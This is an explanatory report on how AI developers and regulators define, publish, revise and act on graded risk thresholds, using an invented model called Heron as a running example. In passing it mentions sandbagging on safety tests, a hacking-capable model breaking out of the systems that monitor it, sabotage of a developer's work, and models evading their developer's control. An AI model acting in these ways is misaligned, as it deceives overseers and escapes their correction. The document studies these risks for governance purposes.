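# Graded AI risk thresholds: how levels are defined, published, revised and acted on

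## What a graded risk threshold is and what it triggers

A graded risk threshold is one of an ordered set of risk levels, each tied in advance to a particular response. Developers of the most capable AI models use these levels to decide when a model needs tighter security, stricter limits on its use, or a halt to its development. They describe the levels in a safety framework, a public document that also gives the criterion for reaching each level and the safeguards that then apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, describes the basic form as an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

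Developers have two reasons to settle this beforehand. Some safeguards take a long time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that decisions about safety may become ad hoc if levels aren't fixed in advance. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it has an interest in the arrangement. But its argument is reasonable, because a company that has already finished an expensive model is badly placed to start deciding how much danger is acceptable.

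### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the mitigations each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical. OpenAI has since described that version as a planning guide written well before any model came near its levels.

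In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). More than a dozen companies had published frameworks by the middle of 2025. GovAI counts the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that built on company frameworks. The wording a company chose for its own planning can therefore matter to a regulator now.

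### The parts of a threshold, followed through one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. The developer, the model and the test results below are all invented. The developer's framework has two levels for hacking ability, and the developer needs to determine whether Heron has reached the upper one.

An escalation criterion is the published statement of what must be true for a model to move up a level. A model meets the criterion for Heron's upper level if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This criterion closely follows part of Critical, the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in late October 2026. A criterion should be based on a threat model, which is an account of how the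 capability would lead to harm. OpenAI sets levels only for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

**The indicators.** Checking Heron's criterion directly would mean letting Heron loose on real banks and hospitals, so the developer runs evaluations instead, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results serve as indicators, meaning evidence of whether the criterion is met. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and for each evaluation it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as attacks staged by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, which give warning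 before a model reaches the level itself.

Heron's automated test has 100 programs with planted flaws, and the developer has set the warning score at 60. Heron solves 71. Specialists then give it two weeks with twelve well-defended systems in a closed laboratory, and it breaks into three using previously unknown flaws.

How much these figures mean depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has a capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model may have refused to hack or lacked the right software tools. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its policy that some of its evaluations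 up to October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely.

The criterion does not define "many", so someone has to decide whether three out of twelve is enough. The formal decision that a model has or has not reached a level is called a **determination**. At OpenAI, evaluation results inform the determination, but it also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The reviewers can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or they can ask for more research.

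A developer may also escalate as a precaution, without having proved that a model has reached a level, if it cannot rule that level out. Ruling out a level means showing with enough confidence that the model is below it. Several developers escalated on this basis in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra, and on September 1 it determined that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Heron's reviewers cannot rule out the upper level either. They disagree about what counts as "many" and suspect that better tools would have raised the count, so they recommend treating Heron as if it had reached the upper level.

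**Who decides.** At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. Outside experts may advise or publish reviews, but the company and the bodies that govern it make the decision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, because a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below the threshold.

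Heron's chief executive accepts the recommendation, and the safeguards for the upper level now apply. Safeguards include security against theft of the model and measures against misuse by customers and harmful behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its lower level, High. A model at the upper level, Critical, also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. At Nvidia, a higher score mostly changes who must approve the risk assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve published frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight, according to Anterola and colleagues.

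Reaching even the top level does not usually bar a model from public release permanently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that work in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has a dangerous capability, and then whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough for release or further training. A model can therefore have a dangerous capability and still be widely released. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released this model to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections it had built for Astra. In Heron's case, the developer stops training for six weeks, moves the model to a more secure network, and then offers it to a few vetted security firms. Schuett and colleagues use the term "red line" for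 a limit that no safeguard can lift.

**Moving down a level.** A year later, software makers have fixed most flaws of the kind that Heron finds. Its developer's framework has no rule for deciding whether Heron still belongs at the upper level, and real frameworks contain much more on moving up than on moving down. They do have a provision about rivals, but it lowers the safeguards without changing the model's level. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it.

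A developer can also rewrite the framework. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing but no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the capabilities it first had in mind did not require those safeguards. That may well have been right, but rewriting the framework is a clumsy way to correct a level. The lack of an ordinary way to lower a level could also give people some reason to hesitate before declaring one.

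### Four kinds of threshold

Heron's levels depend on what the model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these from three other kinds.

A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this figure alongside the 10<sup>26</sup> in a former US reporting rule. Compute is easy to measure but is a crude guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a risky model with less compute, and many large models may be harmless. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter.

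A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The standard example comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Risk thresholds are the kind of threshold closest to what people care about. But AI developers have no records of catastrophic harm comparable to aviation regulators' long records of how aircraft fail.

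For an outcome threshold, the developer starts from a result it considers intolerable and works backwards through the scenarios that could produce it. Meta, which uses this approach, might begin with an attack using a biological weapon, list what an attacker would need, and test whether its model would enable a step that no other tool would.

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum says these thresholds are popular as a compromise, because capabilities indicate danger better than compute does and developers can already test for them, whereas they cannot yet reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

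The drawback of the compromise is that a capability is only a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out the surrounding circumstances, such as who the attackers are, and that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete way of causing harm. For example, Heron breaks into three systems out of twelve whether its users are a few vetted security firms or anyone who downloads it, but the danger in those two cases is very different. This is a reason to combine different kinds of threshold. A regulator could use compute to choose which models to test, and a developer could use risk estimates to set its capability thresholds. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also preferred several kinds of threshold, each with its own purpose.

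### Vague, testable and numerical criteria

When a criterion is vague, two honest reviewers can disagree about the same evidence and have no further test to settle it. "Many hardened systems" is somewhat vague, and not only about the number of systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) asks whether a model counts as able to attack a hardened target when a novice is using it or when an expert is. Testers who leave out the expert may underestimate the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of "thousands of people". It gave the definition partial credit, asked how many thousands, and objected that OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to the definition.

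A qualitative criterion can be testable without a numerical cutoff if it specifies who is using the model, for what task, and compared with what, so that an evaluator can design a test the model might pass or fail. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons comes fairly close to meeting this standard. It concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, "a small number" means something like hundreds, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

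That last comparison measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from having the model. Researchers first studied uplift mostly through qualitative demonstrations and have since moved to randomised controlled trials, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). These trials randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' performance. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's is fixed at 2023, OpenAI's biological criterion uses the tools of 2021, and Microsoft compares a model with whatever is currently available, including models that anyone can download. Against a moving baseline like Microsoft's, a model's measured uplift shrinks as its rivals improve, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise undetected.

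A numerical criterion replaces the disputed word with a figure. The companies xAI and Magic set thresholds by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. If Heron's framework had said "at least a quarter of these twelve systems", three would have been enough and the reviewers would have had nothing to debate. They would still have owed the public an explanation of why the framework used a quarter and those twelve systems. A figure does not always remove the need for judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for the automation of AI research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but someone must also decide whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The company revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

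## How developers word their levels

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each publish a different set of levels. OpenAI, Google and Meta all cover cyberattacks, for example, while Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for them. Even where two companies cover the same danger, they may differ on who the attacker is, how much the model must help, and how bad the result must be. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if both companies agree on what it can do.

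### The four ladders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical, and the areas to three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. Critical means that it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

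OpenAI also lists five research categories that have no levels. One is autonomous replication, and another is sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's listed response for replication is to make it a tracked category, which would mean writing a level for it once OpenAI understood the danger well enough to measure it.

The only addition to the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework is a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

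Anthropic modelled its first set of AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. In the 2023 version, AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered models that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, and ASL-2 covered the leading models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. The ASL label at first applied to both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted it to the safeguards and added separate capability thresholds to show when a model needed them. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research.

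Version 3, released in February 2026, replaces numbered levels for future models with a table of four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, one column describes what Anthropic plans to do and another what it thinks every leading developer should do. In the industry-wide column, Anthropic mostly asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In November the company was considering a further update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

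Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The current version, 3.1 of April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far Google has written these lower levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

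Meta bases its levels on outcome thresholds. In version 1.1 of its original framework, Meta rated a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to a catastrophic outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. It rated a model high if the model gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it, and would not release that model. Because of the word "uniquely", a model could avoid the critical level if a rival had already released one that enabled the same attack.

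Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 8, 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework is still based on outcomes and threat scenarios, and it covers loss of control as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber level, phrase by phrase

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

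A model reaches Critical if, with the right tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Some of the wording is clear. Security specialists broadly agree on what a zero-day is, and "tool-augmented" means the tester should give the model its tools. Other phrases can reasonably be read in at least two ways. The invented model Heron, which broke into three of twelve well-defended systems in a closed laboratory, would pass on some readings and fail on others.

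| Phrase | A demanding assessor | A less demanding assessor |
|---|---|---|
| "functional" | The exploit works reliably on the system as its owner runs it | The exploit worked once in the laboratory |
| "all severity levels" | The model finds the most damaging kind of flaw in most of the systems | The flaws it found, taken together, range from minor to severe |
| "many" | Dozens of systems, or most of those tested | More than a couple |
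| "hardened" | Security staff are watching and responding | The software is up to date and has the standard protections |
| "critical systems" | Power grids, hospitals, banks | Widely used software that such places depend on |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helps after the first instruction | Nobody guides the attack, but someone may set up tools and restart a stalled run |

Six phrases with two readings each make 64 possible versions of the criterion. Many of these would classify a very weak or very strong model the same way. They would differ mainly on models near the threshold, where a company most needs the criterion.

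OpenAI gives no number for "many", and it also does not say what to count. If one of Heron's three flaws is in an operating system that runs on a hundred million machines, that could count as one system or a hundred million. Counting machines instead of products would make Heron look alarming rather than weak. OpenAI's explanation of the risk, printed next to the criterion, does not clarify what to count, since it refers to exploits for "all software", which is far more than "many".

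The difference between High and Critical also depends partly on one adverb, since the targets are "reasonably hardened" at High and "hardened" at Critical. Meta's original framework was more specific. One of its outcomes was the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, with full patching and multi-factor authentication given as examples, so a tester could build such a network. The standard will still change over time because defenders now use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and a system that counted as hardened in 2023 may be an easy target today.

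OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that the company's model Astra had reached Critical, loosely paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to guide every third step would fit that description but fail the published criterion on almost any reading. The announcement also left out "of all severity levels" and the word "critical" before "systems". Three weeks earlier, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had given the requirement as "little or no human guidance". These paraphrases don't change the criterion, and a company writing for the general public has to simplify, but most people will read only the simplified versions and may reasonably believe that the threshold is lower than it is.

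The wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds also affects when its safeguards against misalignment apply. Of OpenAI's three areas, only cybersecurity has a High level that requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and they apply when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model good at hacking might break out of the systems that monitor it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, singles out the cyber thresholds as a worry, partly because so much else depends on them. If the assessors set the cyber threshold too high, the safeguards against misalignment will also arrive late.

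### The same danger at other companies

A model reaches Google's cyber level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google explains in a footnote that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. It does not define "severe", even in the framework's glossary, and "sufficient" only means enough to produce the severe harm.

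An assessor at Google therefore has a different job from one at OpenAI. The Google assessor has to test the model and also estimate expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google's criterion is a risk threshold without a figure. The version in use when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 came closer to having one, because the same level required that a model cut the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by an order of magnitude (about tenfold). That was also hard to measure, but two assessors would at least have been trying to measure the same quantity.

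A "critical" rating also leads to different responses at the two companies. At its Critical level, OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a Google model reaches its critical cyber level, Google recommends a moderately strict standard of security for the model and requires protections against misuse before outside release, but not before internal use or further development. Google's critical cyber level therefore looks more like OpenAI's High level in its consequences.

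The companies word their levels for biological and chemical weapons more similarly, probably because they have similar threat models. OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, where a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's lower threshold, in both version 2.2 of its policy and the current version, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

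OpenAI's wording requires that the novice be able to create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the novice be able to create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Suppose a model can teach someone to grow a pathogen but can't help them spread it. There is a strong case that this model is at OpenAI's High level and a much weaker case that it has crossed Anthropic's threshold.

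The upper levels differ more. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and also a model that, given the right equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic's upper threshold in version 2.2 covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current threshold concerns replacing world-leading specialists, and it covers weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. This version is more useful to testers because it specifies a particular obstacle, and they can check whether the model removes it.

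The companies' levels also cover different weapons. Google's level covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons among its research categories, and Anthropic dropped them from its thresholds in version 3.

**AI research.** All three companies have a level for models that speed up AI development. They use more numbers to define it than they do for other risks, but the numbers differ between companies.

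| Developer | Wording of the level, condensed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Lower threshold: fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: dramatically accelerates the rate of scaling |
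| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation |
| Google, acceleration | Has already been used to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google, automation | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

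Suppose AI tools double the pace of progress at all three companies. Anthropic would be at its threshold if it judged automation a plausible cause and expected the trend to speed up progress further. OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up at its Critical level, although it might still conclude it had a superhuman research agent. Google would have to decide whether twice as fast counts as "substantially" faster, and I suspect most people would say it does.

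Because progress compounds, the gap between a doubled pace and a fivefold one is larger than it sounds. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. By the same arithmetic, a year at a fivefold pace would bring a gain of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI requires the faster pace to last only several months and does not measure progress in this way, but it shows that two companies can both set a level for "dramatic" acceleration and mean very different things.

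Verb tense also affects when a model reaches a level. Google's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so a model can reach it only after the speed-up has happened. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects. OpenAI labels one of its two conditions a leading indicator and the other a lagging indicator. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because the condition that is easier to verify is met too late to give much warning.

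### Google's alert thresholds and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level because it tests models at intervals, and a model might pass a critical level between full assessments. The alert is meant to go off early enough to prevent that. Google can base the alert on test results, expert opinion or other evidence, and it may test more often if progress is so fast that the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level no longer seems wide enough.

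In its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any area but had passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Google thought that a revised version of the model might reach the critical level in the following months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began to put a response plan in place.

The alert let Google start on safeguards without first settling whether the model was dangerous. With only the critical level, Google's finding would have been "not reached", and the company would have had no agreed reason to act. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google gave its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra cyber tests. By October 2026 Google was publishing separate assessments of Gemini 4 Argon against its critical and tracked levels. The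 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

After a model sets off an alert, Google's response plan may include "updating the alert threshold" if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert was badly placed to begin with. But Google sets the alert, interprets it and can move it, and it does not publish a rule for deciding whether an alert was badly placed or is just inconvenient.

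Anthropic has no early threshold for automated research. It notes in its policy that "it may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards.

### How outside assessors have scored the wording

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in its study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI drew the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. It then weighted the criteria and combined the scores into a percentage for each company.

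The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score only 52%.

One of the biggest gaps was risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, ideally given as the probability of a certain amount of harm. Almost no company gave one as a number. SaferAI wanted companies to derive measurable indicators from such a figure, so that a particular test result would require a particular strength of safeguard, and it marked companies down when their indicators remained qualitative. Without the figure, a reader can learn that a company will act when a model provides "significant" help, but not how much danger the company thinks that represents.

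SaferAI graded documents, so its scores do not reflect any exact cutoffs that a company has but does not publish. OpenAI, for example, sets warning scores for its tests in advance but does not print them in its framework. The criteria also come from industries with long records of accidents, so a low score partly reflects how young the AI field is. Several of the frameworks have also changed since SaferAI graded them. None of this accounts for the missing risk tolerances, which a company could state as policy today even if it could not yet measure whether it was meeting them.

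METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a simpler comparison that records whether each of twelve policies contains a given element. All twelve explain how the company will update the policy, but only seven deal with elicitation. This is a serious omission in the other five, because even a perfectly worded threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

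The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. One of its expert reviewers complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. I think this is a worse fault than vague wording, because readers can at least dispute a vague criterion, but they have no reasoning to examine when a company doesn't explain how a test score relates to its criterion.

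### Why developers prefer words

Developers defend their inexact wording mainly by saying they don't yet know enough to be exact. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

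Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the point at which a model would become dangerous. When the company reviewed its first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates and stopped naming its tests in advance. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

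I find this persuasive as an argument about tests. If a company commits to one set of hacking problems and models solve all of them within six months, the commitment becomes useless or even misleading, so it is better to let the testers choose harder problems.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the criterion itself vague. OpenAI could say whether "many" refers to products or machines, and whether a person may restart a stalled run, and still change its tests every month. Anthropic does something like this in the footnotes to its threshold for novel weapons, where it explains its terms but leaves the choice of tests open. Such a definition may turn out to be wrong, and the company would then have to revise it in public, which would be embarrassing but useful.

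Flexible wording also causes problems for the developer. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. It has also had trouble applying its own wording. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

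## What laws require before release and after an incident

The laws that now cover the largest AI developers mostly let the companies word their own risk levels. European and Californian rules push developers to set thresholds before releasing a model, but developers still choose where to set them. The rules are more specific about incidents, listing particular harms and setting deadlines in days or hours, although a developer may never see many of those harms.

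### The European Union's measurable tiers

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which regulators presume when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act defines systemic risks as dangers that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, people's rights or society, and can spread through the many products built on a model. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point to a second marker, which is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. They add that the compute figure may change as the technology does.

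The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the extra duties in more detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says providers can rely on to comply with the Act. Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a signatory sets acceptance criteria for how much systemic risk it will tolerate, judges whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decides on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using the model.

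CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that providers compare their risk estimates with tiers that "must be measurable and based on model capabilities". Providers must also define the tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as pre-commitment, because a company must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it has a finished model and a release date.

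A tier can be "measurable" in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, some test result bears on it. OpenAI's Critical cyber level would qualify, since testers can count the systems a model breaks into. In the strong sense, two assessors with the same results should reach the same answer, so OpenAI would have to define "many", "hardened" and several other words. The strong sense seems closer to the purpose of a pre-commitment, because a company that can decide in release week what "many" means has not committed itself to much.

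Even under the strong reading, each company would set its own threshold. CSET notes that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the advance criteria are meant to stop them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A company that moves its threshold at the last minute could therefore be found in breach of the Code, but one that chose a very high threshold a year earlier would have a good case that it had complied.

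The Code widens the range of dangers a company has to consider by naming four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. A company's own published levels may cover only some of these risks. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its levels in 2025, and Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks.

### California's figure for harm

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's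 AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

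- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This numerical risk threshold is incomplete because it gives a severity but no probability. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 200 people. The death toll is well above the figure, but someone has to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material", and the developer does so first.

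The condition about human oversight also produces odd results. If a hypothetical model, Heron, shut down a port on its own and caused $2 billion of damage, that would fit the definition. The same attack might not fit if a criminal gang guided Heron through every step, because a human was supervising.

California is stricter about comparisons with other sources. A developer may leave out risks from information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). The developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. That argument was much easier to make under Meta's old critical level, which a model reached only if it "uniquely" enabled an attack.

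The number 50 seems to have come more from negotiation than from science. One California State Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that used 100 people, and another gives 50. New York's legislature also used 100 people, along with $1 billion, in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

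Both figures are far below the harm OpenAI designed its levels around, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A model that could help kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law but not be the kind of danger OpenAI's levels are meant to cover.

SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but they must publish a framework describing how they define and assess them. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could comply with a single threshold. Unlike the Code, the statute does not require tiers to be measurable.

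California law requires the developer to follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months.

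The duty to comply makes a published framework more trustworthy, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. If a developer writes "at least three of these twelve systems", anyone who sees the test results can tell whether it broke its rule. A developer that writes "many" is much safer, and critics have already had to argue over whether a company broke its published framework.

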